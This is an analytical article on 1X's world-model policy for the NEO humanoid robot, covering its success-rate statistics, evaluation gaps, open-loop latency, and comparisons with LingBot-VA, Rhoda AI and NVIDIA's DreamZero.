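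Ye and colleagues hypothesize that robots with more joints will need more play data to train an IDM, because more combinations of commands are possible. They also hypothesize that human-like robots will learn more efficiently from video of people, and suggest that this advantage may outweigh the need for more play data.

### What other robots have learned from human video

Human video can help robots, including some that look nothing like people. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks that were missing from its robot data. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. Using 20 minutes of video of another gripper robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The margins of error are wide, but the human video should have helped much less if a human-like body were essential.

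Human video also gave better results in a larger comparison. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a WAM on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both further on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The version that started with human video had success rates 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. The researchers credit the greater variety of places, objects and activities in the human video. However, they had to estimate hand positions in that video and still needed robot data to adapt the model to the robot's body.

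Developers can also bridge part of the visual gap by editing the training video, so the robot doesn't have to look human. *HumanEgo* (2026) uses a program to paint a virtual gripper over the person's arm, then trains a system on minutes of the edited human video, without any robot data.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that human video gave a VLA no benefit until the model had trained on a wide variety of robot data. After that, human video helped substantially, for example raising success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%. But at clearing a table of new objects, the robot scored only 25% after training on human data, against 65% with data from the robot itself. The researchers also found it too hard to judge from video how far a person's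 hand was open during a grasp, so the model learned when to close its gripper from robot data alone.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to 1X's argument because its robots have five-fingered hands. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, errors in predicting the wrist's position fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect this is due to differences between human and robot bodies and mistakes in estimating people's hand movements from video. 1X avoids the estimation mistakes because its video model learns from the images themselves, but it still faces the differences between bodies.

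That pattern suggests NEO will more easily learn from human video where to move its hand than how to use its fingers. To show how much NEO's body contributes, 1X would need to compare a human-like robot and a gripper robot trained on the same human video, which none of these experiments did.

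## What 1X measured on the robot

1X's January post reports three sets of trials on the real NEO: a test of the finished model on eight tasks, a test of choosing the best of several generated videos, and a comparison of three versions of the model. 1X ran and scored all of them itself.

### Eight tasks, 30 attempts each

In the main test, NEO attempted eight tasks 30 times each: steaming a shirt, grabbing chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can, scrubbing a dish, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal. For each attempt, the system generated one video and NEO carried out the movements inferred from it, even if the video was poor.

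NEO never managed to draw the smiley face or pour the cereal. Both tasks are marked zero in the chart, and 1X describes drawing and pouring as still challenging. The other six tasks have bars above zero but no printed figures, so their percentages can only be estimated by eye. One success in 30 is 3.3 percentage points, so a small misreading of a bar can add or remove a success. In the text, 1X says only that the model has "stable success rates across diverse action primitives", meaning different basic kinds of movement, and that dish scrubbing was the hardest of the six.

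1X doesn't explain why pouring and drawing scored zero. Both depend on things that a video shows poorly, such as how hard a pen presses on paper. Both are also easier for someone who can watch the result and adjust, but NEO doesn't look again once it starts to move. NEO did succeed at least once with a watering can, which also involves pouring, perhaps because a plant pot requires less precise aim.

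The post also doesn't define success. Success is clear for the chips, since NEO either has them in its hand or doesn't, but it is less clear for ironing. An attempt lasted about five seconds, the length of one generated video, which is enough time to push an iron across part of a shirt but not to iron the whole shirt. If 1X counted one pass over the cloth as a success, a high success rate would mean only that NEO can make an ironing movement, though that is still notable for a robot with no ironing in its training data.

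### What 30 attempts can show

If NEO succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the success rate measured over *n* attempts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, that is about 9 percentage points. The error bars in 1X's charts extend one standard error in each direction, and a range that wide contains the true rate about two-thirds of the time. The usual 95% range is roughly twice as wide. The table gives both ranges for a few possible results. Its 95% ranges use Wilson's method, which is more accurate for very high and very low rates.

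| Successes in 30 | Measured rate | One standard error | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 points | 0–11% |
| 3 | 10% | 5 points | 3–26% |
| 6 | 20% | 7 points | 10–37% |
| 15 | 50% | 9 points | 33–67% |
| 24 | 80% | 7 points | 63–90% |

The simple formula gives a standard error of zero for the top row because there were no successes, which understates the uncertainty. A robot with a true success rate of 5% at pouring cereal would still have a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.95³⁰). At a true rate of 10%, the chance falls to 4%. The two zeros therefore rule out a true rate much above 10%, but they don't show that NEO is incapable of either task.

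1X argues that NEO doesn't need high success rates yet, because "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" lets it improve by learning from its own attempts. At a success rate of 20%, NEO would need about 500 attempts to collect 100 successful examples. At 1%, it would need about 10,000, and a person or program would have to identify the successes. If NEO never succeeded, this approach would give it no successful examples to copy. The January post contains no results from this kind of learning.

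Small samples make comparisons harder still. When two tasks or two models have success rates near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 13 points, so a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance. If the chart showed 40% for one task and 60% for another, that would not be enough to conclude that NEO was better at the second.

Thirty attempts is still more than many robotics groups make. *HaWMPO* (2026), which improves a VLA by training it inside a world model, reports 20 attempts per method on each of two real-robot tasks. On one of them, putting a tissue in a box, the original policy succeeded 15 times, an earlier world-model method 16 times and the new method 17 times. The apparently steady progress from 75% to 80% to 85% therefore reflects one more success at each step.

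Consistent results across several tasks can make up for small samples. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), each success rate comes from 25 attempts, and policies improved with the new world model scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those improved with an existing one. A 12-point lead is a difference of only three attempts, but the new model led on all four real-robot tasks, which would happen by chance only one time in 16 if the two were equally good. *WEVO* (2026) reports only 20 attempts per task, but its best method averaged 75% success over three tasks, compared with 48% for a method that learned from the same real-robot data without a world model. With 60 attempts per method, that gap is about three times its standard error.

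All of these experiments compared one method with another on the same tasks and the same robot. 1X's main test had no such comparison, so its rates show how the 1XWM policy performed in those trials but not whether it did better than an alternative.

### Choosing the best of eight videos

When 1X asked NEO to pull a tissue from its box, the model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the whole box. 1X found that NEO succeeded close to 0% of the time when it executed a bad video. Many bad videos are easy to recognize, so 1X tried generating eight at once and executing only the best. The success rate was 45%, compared with 30% with a single video.

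1X doesn't give the number of attempts in this test. The smallest number that gives exactly 30% and 45% is 20, with six successes for the single video and nine for the best of eight. It can't be 30, because 45% of 30 is 13.5. If 1X made 20 attempts with each method, the improvement could easily be luck, because two equally good methods would differ by at least three successes about 40% of the time. It would take about 80 attempts with each method for a 15-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

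The improvement is also much smaller than a simple probability calculation would predict. Suppose each video has an independent 30% chance of leading to success, and a perfect judge always picks one that will work if there is one. NEO would then fail only if all eight videos were bad, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so it would succeed about 94% of the time. The measured rate of 45% is equivalent to fewer than two independent tries.

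Chance alone probably doesn't explain this shortfall. With 20 attempts, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 15%. Eight independent videos would raise even that low rate to about 71%, which is above the highest true rate compatible with the 45% result, about 66%.

One possible reason is that the eight videos contain the same mistakes, because they all start from the same camera image. If the model misjudges the distance to the tissue in one video, it may do so in all of them. For example, if two-thirds of the videos worked in 45% of the starting scenes and none worked in the rest, a single video would succeed 30% of the time (0.45 × 2/3). With eight videos and a perfect judge, the rate would rise to about 45%, and adding more videos would barely change it.

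Errors in execution would produce the same figures. Suppose two-thirds of the videos are good in every scene, but NEO succeeds with only 45% of the good ones, perhaps because its fingers slip on the paper. With a single video, NEO would again succeed 30% of the time. With eight to choose from, the judge would almost always find a good one, so the rate would rise to 45%, and more videos wouldn't raise it further.

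The judge may also have chosen badly. If the eight videos were independent and NEO executed them faithfully, a judge who picked the best video less than a quarter of the time and chose at random otherwise would get 45%.

The published figures fit all of these explanations, and more than one may be correct. 1X could learn more by having NEO execute all eight videos from the same starting scene, resetting the box each time. If NEO usually failed with all of the videos or succeeded with most, the scene would matter more than the choice of video. Executing one video several times would show how much of the failure comes from small variations in the robot and the tissue.

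The answer would affect what 1X should improve next. Choosing better among the eight videos can't fix a distance error that appears in all of them, and generating more videos won't stop fingers slipping, nor will choosing better. 1X says a person can choose the video and a vision-language model could do it instead, but it leaves the best method for future work. Such a model may need training for this, given how poorly the automatic judges did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

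### Three versions of the model on the robot

1X also tested three versions of the model on the robot, the same three whose videos human annotators had rated: the complete model, one without the egocentric human video, and one without either that video or the longer captions. With each version, the robot attempted six of the eight tasks, 30 times per task, for a total of 540 attempts if the complete model's runs are included. 1X left out drawing and pouring. The complete model had scored zero on both, so the other versions could not have scored lower.

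For each task, 1X tested all three versions on the same robot in the same setting, without filtering out bad videos. Keeping the robot and setting the same is useful because robots of the same type can differ slightly, and a change in lighting or table height can affect the result.

The three versions performed similarly at grabbing chips, the only one of the six tasks that resembled NEO's own training data. 1X concludes that such tasks are the least sensitive to changes in data or captions. That is plausible and broadly fits the annotators' ratings. But with 30 attempts per version, two versions could look similar even if one were 10 or 15 percentage points better.

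The three versions differed most clearly on scrubbing a dish, where only the complete model ever succeeded. 1X says the other two misinterpreted the instruction. Longer captions alone were therefore not enough. One explanation is that the human video showed the model what "scrub" looks like from the viewpoint of the person doing it. NEO's own recordings would have helped little with that word.

The strength of this result depends partly on the complete model's success rate, which 1X doesn't state. Against zero successes in 30, the complete model would need at least six for Fisher's exact test to put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 5%. A single success would be almost no evidence of a difference, since either of two equally good versions could have had it by chance. The reported misinterpretation is also evidence, because a version that keeps generating videos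 of the wrong action has a problem that more attempts probably won't solve, whatever the exact success rates are.

1X says it did not control for "blind evaluation or checkpoint selection". Without blind evaluation, the person scoring an attempt may know which version is running. An employee who expects the complete model to perform best might score a half-scrubbed plate more generously without meaning to. The risk is small for the sliding door but larger for ironing, steaming and scrubbing, where success is a matter of degree. The usual remedy takes little effort. A colleague who doesn't know which version ran can score recordings of the attempts in random order.

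The other gap concerns checkpoints, which can differ noticeably in quality. If 1X happened to pick a good checkpoint of the complete model and a mediocre one of another version, the robot would do better with the complete model even if the training recipes were equally good. Repeating each task 30 times doesn't rule this out, because every repetition uses the same checkpoint. In 2025, 1X tested whether an earlier policy should receive the robot's joint positions as input. It plotted a predicted success rate for every checkpoint before running some of them on the robot, but the January post has no similar chart.

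1X cautiously reports "a connection" between changes that improve the videos and success on the robot. It doesn't give a correlation or claim that every change helped on every task. The tissue test supports the connection more directly, because 1X observed what happened when NEO executed visibly bad videos. A bad video almost guarantees failure, but the figures don't show how often a good one leads to success. 1X could have reported this by having someone rate each clip before the robot moved.

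### Missing comparisons

The most obvious missing comparison is with a VLA. 1X already had one, Redwood, which it described as able to fetch objects, move around the home and open doors. Redwood could have attempted at least the chips and sliding-door tasks in the same setting. If the 1XWM policy opened the door in 60% of attempts, that would be impressive if Redwood managed 10% but disappointing if it managed 90%. A fair test on ironing would also have to exclude ironing from the VLA's data, because the 1XWM policy's robot data contains none.

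1X also didn't test a version without web-video pretraining. All three versions began from the same generator, already trained on web-scale video, so the comparison measures the effects of the human video and captions added later but not the contribution of the web video, which is central to 1X's press release. A fair test of that contribution would require training a second model with 14 billion parameters, which would take a lot of compute. With less compute, 1X could adapt several existing video generators of different quality to NEO in the same way. If the robot's success rose with the quality of the original generator, 1X would have some evidence that improvements in general video models carry over to NEO.

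None of the trials included a task longer than five seconds. Most household chores consist of many short steps, and each step adds a chance of failure. If a chore had ten steps and NEO succeeded at each one 90% of the time, it would finish the chore about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 60% per step, it would finish less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that NEO can't notice a failed step and try again. Doing so would help a lot, but the January system wasn't built for it.

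1X also chose the tasks, objects and rooms for the trials, rather than having outsiders pick unfamiliar homes. Even a company acting honestly could settle on a table of convenient height or a door with an easy handle. Each task in the three-version comparison had a single setting, so the standard errors describe how much the results would vary if 1X repeated the task there. They don't measure the variation from one kitchen to another, which could be much larger.

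If the door and the robot start in nearly the same places each time, replaying a recorded movement without a video model might also open the door fairly often. 1X doesn't say how far it moved the objects between attempts. A playback test would have shown how much each task required NEO to respond to what it saw.

1X reports no success rate for some of its most striking demonstrations. Its press release advertised hair brushing, but the trials didn't include it. The technical post also shows two-handed tasks and interactions with people as pairs of generated and real videos, and 1X calls the evidence before its measured trials "anecdotal examples". NEO's real movements often look much like the generated ones, which shows that the system can work. But 1X doesn't give the number of attempts behind each video, so readers can't tell how often it works.

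### Results since January

1X has made further claims about the system since January without giving new measurements. Nine days after the technical post, Eric Jang announced that he was leaving the company. In *leaving 1x* (2026), he named the world model as one of several projects that showed "a realistic path towards the product working" and wrote that more was coming.

In June, 1X (2026) announced the 1X World Model Lab, a research group led by Sam Sinha, who had worked on video generators at Luma AI. 1X says that advances in the world model let NEO carry out tasks zero-shot, meaning without having seen any examples of them. The announcement gives no success rates, numbers of attempts or new comparisons. 1X's research page still lists the January post first and includes no later robot trials of the 1XWM policy.

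The announcement describes a change of method. The new lab argues that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem" and plans to pretrain its own models from the start on web video, human video, simulation and robot data, instead of adapting a finished video generator. If that works, the January rates will apply to a method the company no longer uses.

NEO's hardware has also changed since the published trials, which took place about six months before 1X presented the robot's new hands. Better hands might help with pouring and drawing, but the 70 hours of NEO recordings show the old ones. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that the improved hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. 1X could measure any progress by repeating the eight tasks with the new hands and publishing the number of successes for each.

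## Speed and feedback while the robot moves

1X's January system takes longer to plan a movement than NEO takes to make it. According to 1X, the video model takes 11 seconds on several GPUs to generate five seconds of video, and the inverse dynamics model (IDM) takes another second to extract the commands. The company hasn't published newer timings.

If NEO stands still while the system computes, each round takes 11 + 1 + 5 = 17 seconds, and the robot moves for 29% of that time. A chore with a minute of movement would need 12 clips and take almost three and a half minutes. That might be acceptable in a robot that works while its owner is out. The bigger problem is that nothing NEO's cameras record during the five seconds of movement changes the plan. This is open-loop control, whereas a robot under closed-loop control keeps correcting its movements from new observations.

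### A glass that slips

The system takes its camera image before it starts generating, so the image is 12 seconds old when NEO begins to move and 17 seconds old when it stops. If someone slides a cup along the counter during the wait, NEO reaches to where the cup used to be.

Things can also go wrong after NEO has started moving. Suppose it picks up a wet glass, which starts to slide and falls two seconds later, with two seconds of the movement left. In the generated video the glass stayed in the hand, so NEO follows the remaining commands, moving its empty hand to the shelf and opening it there. The system can take a new image when the movement ends, but it then needs 12 seconds to compute, so NEO can't respond until 14 seconds after the glass fell.

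To save the glass, the robot would have to turn a new image into a new command in less than two seconds. If the glass slid at 10 centimeters a second, the robot would have 0.4 seconds.

Robot motors normally have their own sensors and fast controllers that keep each joint close to its target angle, and NEO's soft arms absorb small errors. Neither corrects the motion if a glass has moved since the robot planned it. The slip sensors in NEO's new hands, which 钟 describes, could trigger a quick reflex, but 1X would have to add that reflex.

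The same delay rules out tasks in which each movement depends on the result of the last contact. A person fitting a plug into a socket feels it catch on the edge, shifts it slightly and pushes again. A robot following a five-second plan can't react this way, so the plan must either get the position right the first time or include the correction in advance.

### What replanning requires

1X proposes faster inference for reactive and contact-rich tasks. For tasks longer than five seconds, it proposes closed-loop replanning with memory to handle drift and things the camera can't see, and to recover from mistakes.

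To keep NEO moving without pauses, 1X would have to make the whole process at least 2.4 times faster and run it while the robot moves. Shorter clips alone wouldn't be enough, because the video model needs 2.2 seconds of computing for each second of video. If the time shrinks in proportion to the clip, half a second of movement would still take 1.1 seconds to generate.

If the system computes the next clip while the robot is still moving, that clip has to start from a scene that doesn't exist yet. The system could use the last frame of the current clip in place of a photograph, but then errors could build up from clip to clip, which is called drift. If each clip left the hand a centimeter farther to the left than planned, the hand would be 5 centimeters off after five clips, and the system would have no real image showing the error.

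A new camera image corrects drift but shows only the present. A closed drawer looks the same before and after NEO has searched it, so a system that plans from one image may search it again. 1X therefore wants its system to have memory as well.

### How LingBot-VA closes the loop

LingBot-VA, a 2026 system from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, also predicts video before it infers actions, but in short segments, and it observes the scene between them. NVIDIA considers this, and not only LingBot-VA's larger scale, the important difference from UniPi, which planned a whole video at once.

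Robbyant starts from a version of Wan with 5 billion parameters. In an ordinary video generator, every frame of a clip can influence every other, including earlier ones. This makes it awkward to insert a real image halfway through, because the frames on both sides depend on the one it replaces. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, therefore retrain the model to be causal, which means that each chunk of video depends only on what came before it. The robot then repeats four steps:

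1. The model predicts the next few frames from the instruction, the real images so far and the robot's past actions.
2. It infers the commands that would lead to those frames.
3. The robot carries out the commands while its cameras record what happens.
4. The program puts the real images into the model's memory in place of the predicted ones.

The calculation in each round resembles 1X's division of the task, with the history added:

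*p*(next frames, actions | history) = *p*(next frames | history) × *p*(actions | next frames, history)

The history makes both predictions easier. A single image may not show whether the gripper is already holding something, but earlier images and commands often do. The program stores the network's intermediate results for past images and actions so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again in every round.

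One part of the network, the video expert, predicts the frames, and a much narrower part, the action expert, infers the commands. Each has its own weights, but they share attention, which combines information from different parts of the network's input, so information passes between them in every layer. 1X's IDM, by contrast, is a separate network that receives only pairs of finished frames.

LingBot-VA also saves time by not finishing its predicted video. During training, the researchers often add noise to the frames that the action expert receives, so it learns to work from blurry ones. The robot's computer can then stop cleaning up the video at about *t* = 0.6, where *t* = 1 is a finished clip. In simulation, cutting the cleanup from 25 steps to 15 left the success rate at 92.9%, while the success rate of a version that predicted no video was 48.3%.

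On the real robot, the researchers cut the cleanup to five steps. One round then takes about half a second on a single workstation GPU and produces 16 commands. 1X's model takes 12 seconds, partly because it is larger, with 14 billion parameters compared with 5.3 billion.

### What happens without real images

A test of LingBot-VA in simulation shows how much drift can lower success rates. The researchers compared a version that waits for each prediction with two that compute the next commands while the robot is still moving. One of these two builds on its own predicted frames, while the other starts from the latest real images and predicts the effect of the commands in progress. The table shows success rates on the RoboTwin benchmark, grouped by the number of steps in a task.

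| How the robot runs | One step | Two steps | Three steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for each prediction | 93.8% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Computes while moving, from predicted frames | 83.3% | 70.3% | 32.9% | 74.3% |
| Computes while moving, from real images | 92.5% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.4% |

The version that relied on predicted frames finished 33% of the three-step tasks. If it had succeeded at each step 83.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would have finished about 58% (0.833³). The tasks differ in other ways, but the gap is what you would expect if errors from one step carried over into the next. With real images, the robot could compute while moving and lose less than two points overall.

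Joining 1X's five-second clips end to end, with each starting from the last generated frame, would be an extreme form of the LingBot-VA version that failed. That version drifted even though its predictions cover a much shorter stretch of movement.

### LingBot-VA on a real robot

Li and colleagues tested LingBot-VA on six tasks with a two-armed robot, 20 attempts each, after training it on 50 demonstrations of each task. They compared it with π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and Genie Envisioner, another system based on video prediction, both trained on the same demonstrations. They tested all three from the same starting positions. The table gives the number of successes out of 20.

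| Task | LingBot-VA | π0.5 | Genie Envisioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make breakfast | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Pick up screws | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Unpack a delivery | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Insert tubes | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Fold clothes | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Fold pants | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Total of 120 | 71 | 47 | 2 |

LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by 20 percentage points, about three times the standard error, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it comes from the unpacking and pants-folding tasks. On the breakfast, tube and clothes tasks, the two systems' results are too close to tell which is better from 20 attempts.

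In the detailed scores, π0.5 completed a larger share of the steps than LingBot-VA when folding clothes, 62.9% against 48.8%, although the researchers write that LingBot-VA leads on all six tasks by both success and this measure of progress. The scoring of the breakfast task, however, favored π0.5. A successful attempt is supposed to complete every step, yet at least one step scored zero in all 20 of π0.5's attempts, including the 14 marked as successes. Applying that rule would reduce π0.5's total successes from 47 to 33.

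These trials show that a robot can predict video in every round and still remain competitive with a strong VLA on tasks with up to ten steps, such as making breakfast. They don't measure the value of feedback, because π0.5 also takes in new observations between action chunks.

Another test measured memory. The robot looks for a block in two boxes, opens the right-hand one and finds it empty. In the training demonstrations the block was equally likely to be in either box, so a policy that forgets what it has just seen has a 50% chance of opening the right-hand box again. LingBot-VA did much better than π0.5 on this task and on one that required wiping a plate exactly six times. 1X would need a similar kind of memory for the searched drawer.

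Li and colleagues warn that memory can also hurt performance, because a policy that relies on its history can learn the usual course of events in its training data too well and may do worse when a person undoes some of the robot's work. Closed-loop control is supposed to help with such surprises by giving the model real images, but the model still has to respond sensibly to a sequence it has never seen.

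Before the 50 demonstrations, Robbyant trained LingBot-VA on about 16,000 hours of robot data, far more than the 470 hours 1X used. The data included simulated recordings and some that people made with handheld grippers. When the researchers skipped this stage and adapted Wan directly to the simulated tasks, the model could still control the robot, but its success rate on the easier version of RoboTwin fell from 92.0% to 80.6%.

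### What 225 Hz means

In July 2026, Robbyant presented LingBot-VA 2.0, a successor built for robots from the start. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining an ordinary video generator to be causal can erase some of what it learned from the web. LingBot-VA 2.0 is instead causal from the beginning of its training on web images and video.

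It also has a new way of compressing video. An ordinary compressor only has to preserve what a clip looks like. Robbyant's also has to match the features of a network trained to recognize what images contain, and a further network condenses the change between two compressed frames into a short code, called a latent action. If *z* is one compressed frame and *z*′ the next, the system has to reconstruct *z*′ approximately as

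*z*′ ≈ *Kz* + *d*

Both *K* and *d* come from the code. *K* moves information from one part of the image to another, as when a cup slides to the left, and *d* adds what movement can't explain, such as the inside of a drawer coming into view. Because the code is too short to hold a whole frame, it mainly records what changed. Frames and actions then share one latent space, and the model can learn both from web video without recorded commands. In a test with smaller models, replacing Wan's compressor with this one raised success on the easier version of RoboTwin from 78.0% to 86.6%.

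The new system computes the robot's next commands while the robot carries out the current ones. For example, while the robot carries out its fifth chunk of commands, the model has real images only up to the end of the fourth. It predicts how the scene will look after the fifth chunk and infers the commands for the sixth, so they are ready when the robot needs them. The system then replaces the prediction with real images from the fifth chunk before the model starts on the seventh.

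The unoptimized system took 927 milliseconds to compute a chunk. The researchers trained a faster version that reaches nearly the same result with two cleanup steps for the video instead of five, and two for the actions instead of ten. This cut the time to 466 milliseconds. Lower numerical precision and more efficient software reduced it to 142 milliseconds. Each chunk contains 32 commands, which works out to about 225 commands a second, the paper's peak rate of 225 Hz.

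The figure is therefore a rate of commands, not of observations. The model takes 0.142 seconds per prediction, so it makes about seven predictions a second. If NEO takes 16 commands a second, 1X's January system produces 80 commands in 12 seconds, which is 6.7 Hz by the same method. That rate makes the robot sound fairly responsive, although it looks at the scene only once every 17 seconds.

Seven looks a second is an upper limit, because the robot also has to carry out the commands. If it carried out all 32 commands in a chunk in 142 milliseconds, it would respond to an unexpected event after one to two chunks, or 0.14 to 0.28 seconds. A glass sliding at 10 centimeters a second would move less than 3 centimeters in that time, so the robot could still save it. But in the first LingBot-VA's simulated tests, the robot carried out 50 commands a second. At that rate, a chunk lasts 0.64 seconds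 and the response takes up to 1.28 seconds, long enough for the glass to slide almost 13 centimeters and fall. A faster computer wouldn't shorten this delay unless the robot looked again before it finished each chunk.

Robbyant shows the robot playing air hockey and picking objects off a moving conveyor belt, which an open-loop system with a 12-second delay could hardly do, but it gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The paper also doesn't compare success before and after each speed improvement, so it's unknown how much the shortcuts reduce accuracy.

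According to Zhang and colleagues, LingBot-VA 2.0 adapts to new tasks from only 10 to 15 demonstrations. Their main real-robot test used 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks, including sorting fruit and tidying objects into a drawer, with one model for all four. They report better overall results than π0.5 and the first LingBot-VA, but the text gives no success rates. Separately, they trained the model on 15 examples of each of four placing tasks, then showed it videos of a person doing new combinations, such as putting a familiar cup on a different plate. The robot succeeded in the examples they present, but they again report no success rate. The claim that the model can adapt from so few demonstrations is plausible for tasks like these, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the first system's 120 attempts.

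### Rhoda AI's separate translator

Rhoda AI, another robotics company, uses a design closer to 1X's. In its *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026), a causal video model predicts a short stretch of the future from hundreds of past frames, and a separate IDM translates that prediction into commands. The company calls this a direct video-action model. The Robot Report says that the cycle repeats every few hundred milliseconds and that Rhoda trains the video model on hundreds of millions of videos before any robot data.

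Rhoda AI says its models perform complex, long tasks reliably with as little as about 10 hours of robot data in total. If others can reproduce that, a closed loop doesn't require nearly as much data as LingBot-VA's 16,000 hours. Most of the effort would shift to training the video model, for which data is easier to find.

Rhoda's design also suggests that 1X could close the loop without giving up its separate IDM, which takes only one of the 12 seconds of computing for a five-second clip. Extracting actions from half a second of video should be much faster, because at an assumed 16 frames a second it would contain one of the IDM's eight-frame windows instead of 73. The video model is harder to speed up. Rhoda and Robbyant now train theirs to be causal from the start, and 1X's new lab could do the same, since it plans to pretrain its own models.

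## Predicting actions with the video, or without finishing it

1X trains its video model and its inverse dynamics model (IDM) separately and uses them together only when NEO is about to move. Several other groups train one network to predict the video and the commands together. Some have also asked whether a robot needs the finished video, since generating it takes most of the time. Their systems stop generating the video partway through, predict something smaller than a picture, or use video only during training.

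### One network for frames and commands

DreamZero, which NVIDIA published in February 2026, is the joint system closest in size to 1X's. It has 14 billion parameters, the same number as 1X's video model, and starts from Wan 2.1. Ye and colleagues added only small parts to Wan: an input for the robot's joint positions, and an input and an output for commands. If a robot has several cameras, DreamZero tiles their pictures into a single frame, so the video model needs no redesign.

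DreamZero learns by flow matching, as many video generators do. It learns to recover 1.6 seconds of video from noise together with the 48 commands that the operator gave in that time, whereas an ordinary generator learns to recover only the video. Training adds the same proportion of noise to the video and the commands, and corrects the same network for errors in either.

To control the robot, the program starts with noise in place of both the frames and the commands, and removes the noise from both together, over several rounds. After the first few rounds, the gripper might be a blur near a door handle, with commands that lead roughly there. Later rounds sharpen both. The robot carries out the commands, and the program then replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera frames, as in LingBot-VA.

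In theory, this is equivalent to predicting a video and then applying an IDM, but Ye and colleagues expect a single network to match the commands to the video better, because it learns both from the same examples and processes them together. Two separate models can each do well in training and still work poorly together. 1X's training doesn't penalize its video model for generating frames that are hard to convert into commands, and its IDM learned from real footage but has to work from generated footage.

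DreamZero's robot followed the generated video closely, even when the video showed a poor way of doing the task. But the paper has no test in which a separate IDM produces the commands while everything else stays the same. Its comparisons vary the training data, the model size and the order in which the model generates frames. The expected advantage is plausible, but the researchers haven't measured it.

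A separate IDM has its own advantages. DreamZero's training examples need an instruction, a video and the matching commands, while 1X can train its IDM without instructions. 1X can also replace its video generator and keep the same IDM, as long as the new generator's clips look enough like the old one's.

### Five hundred hours without much repetition

Robot datasets usually contain many repetitions of each task. For DreamZero, NVIDIA's operators instead recorded about 500 hours of varied, useful work with the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers. They recorded in 22 places, including homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. An average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small steps. 1X used a similar amount of robot data, 470 hours, but trained its video model on only 70 of those hours, nearly all of them picking and placing.

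Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They tested two versions of each. One started from a vision-language model with no robot training, which is the fairer match for DreamZero. The other started from the published VLA, which had already trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots. Both versions then trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step.

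The AgiBot tests covered ten tasks from the training data and ten new ones. Each model attempted each task eight times, spread over four robots in different places, for 80 attempts in each group of tasks. All the places and objects were new. A task counted as new if it needed a different movement or type of object, so folding socks would be new to a robot that had only folded shirts. The new tasks included ironing, painting with a brush, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin.

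They also trained a separate copy of DreamZero on the public DROID recordings and tested it on a single Franka robot arm, with two attempts at each of 20 new tasks. The table gives average task progress, which includes partial credit.

| Test | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
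| Franka, new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

The paper's main result, a more than twofold improvement over VLAs, comes from tests on the AgiBot. On the Franka, DreamZero's progress was about one and a half times that of the best VLA. DreamZero did best at removing the hat, with 85.7% progress, and reached 59.2% at shaking hands.

Progress scores include partial credit, so they can be high even when a robot completes few tasks. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero completed only 9 of its 40 attempts (22.5%). GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3, and differences that small could be due to chance. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them partial credit on many tasks they didn't complete.

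The VLAs without earlier robot training scored close to zero on both groups of AgiBot tasks. In a smaller test of easy picking, placing and wiping, even a VLA scaled up to DreamZero's size made no progress, and often hovered near objects without touching them. This is surprising, since VLAs elsewhere do learn to pick things up. Ye and colleagues blame the variety of the data, because a model that predicts only actions has to work out the physics from it without help. The shared training schedule may also have suited DreamZero better. Giving every model the same number of training steps is a fair way to divide computing, but it doesn't guarantee that each VLA reached its best performance.

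The same small test supports the emphasis on variety. DreamZero scored 50% after training on the 500 varied hours and 33% after training on 500 hours that repeated 70 tasks. The researchers argue that the model has already learned from web video most of what it needs to predict a scene, so it mainly needs robot data to learn which commands go with which movements. Repeating tasks adds few new pairs of movement and command. This fits 1X's decision to train its IDM on unfiltered recordings, and suggests that the limited variety in NEO's other 70 hours may harm 1X's model less than it would harm a VLA.

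A smaller version of DreamZero, with 5 billion parameters, scored only 21% because its videos more often contained impossible events, which the robot then tried to act out.

The advantage shrank when the models were trained on the task first. The researchers trained all the models further on 33 hours of shirt folding, 12 hours of packing fruit and 40 hours of clearing a table, then gave them ten attempts at each task. DreamZero was clearly better than the VLAs at packing fruit but only about as good at the other two tasks. Predicting video seems to help most when the robot has no demonstrations of the task, which is also the situation 1X advertises its model for.

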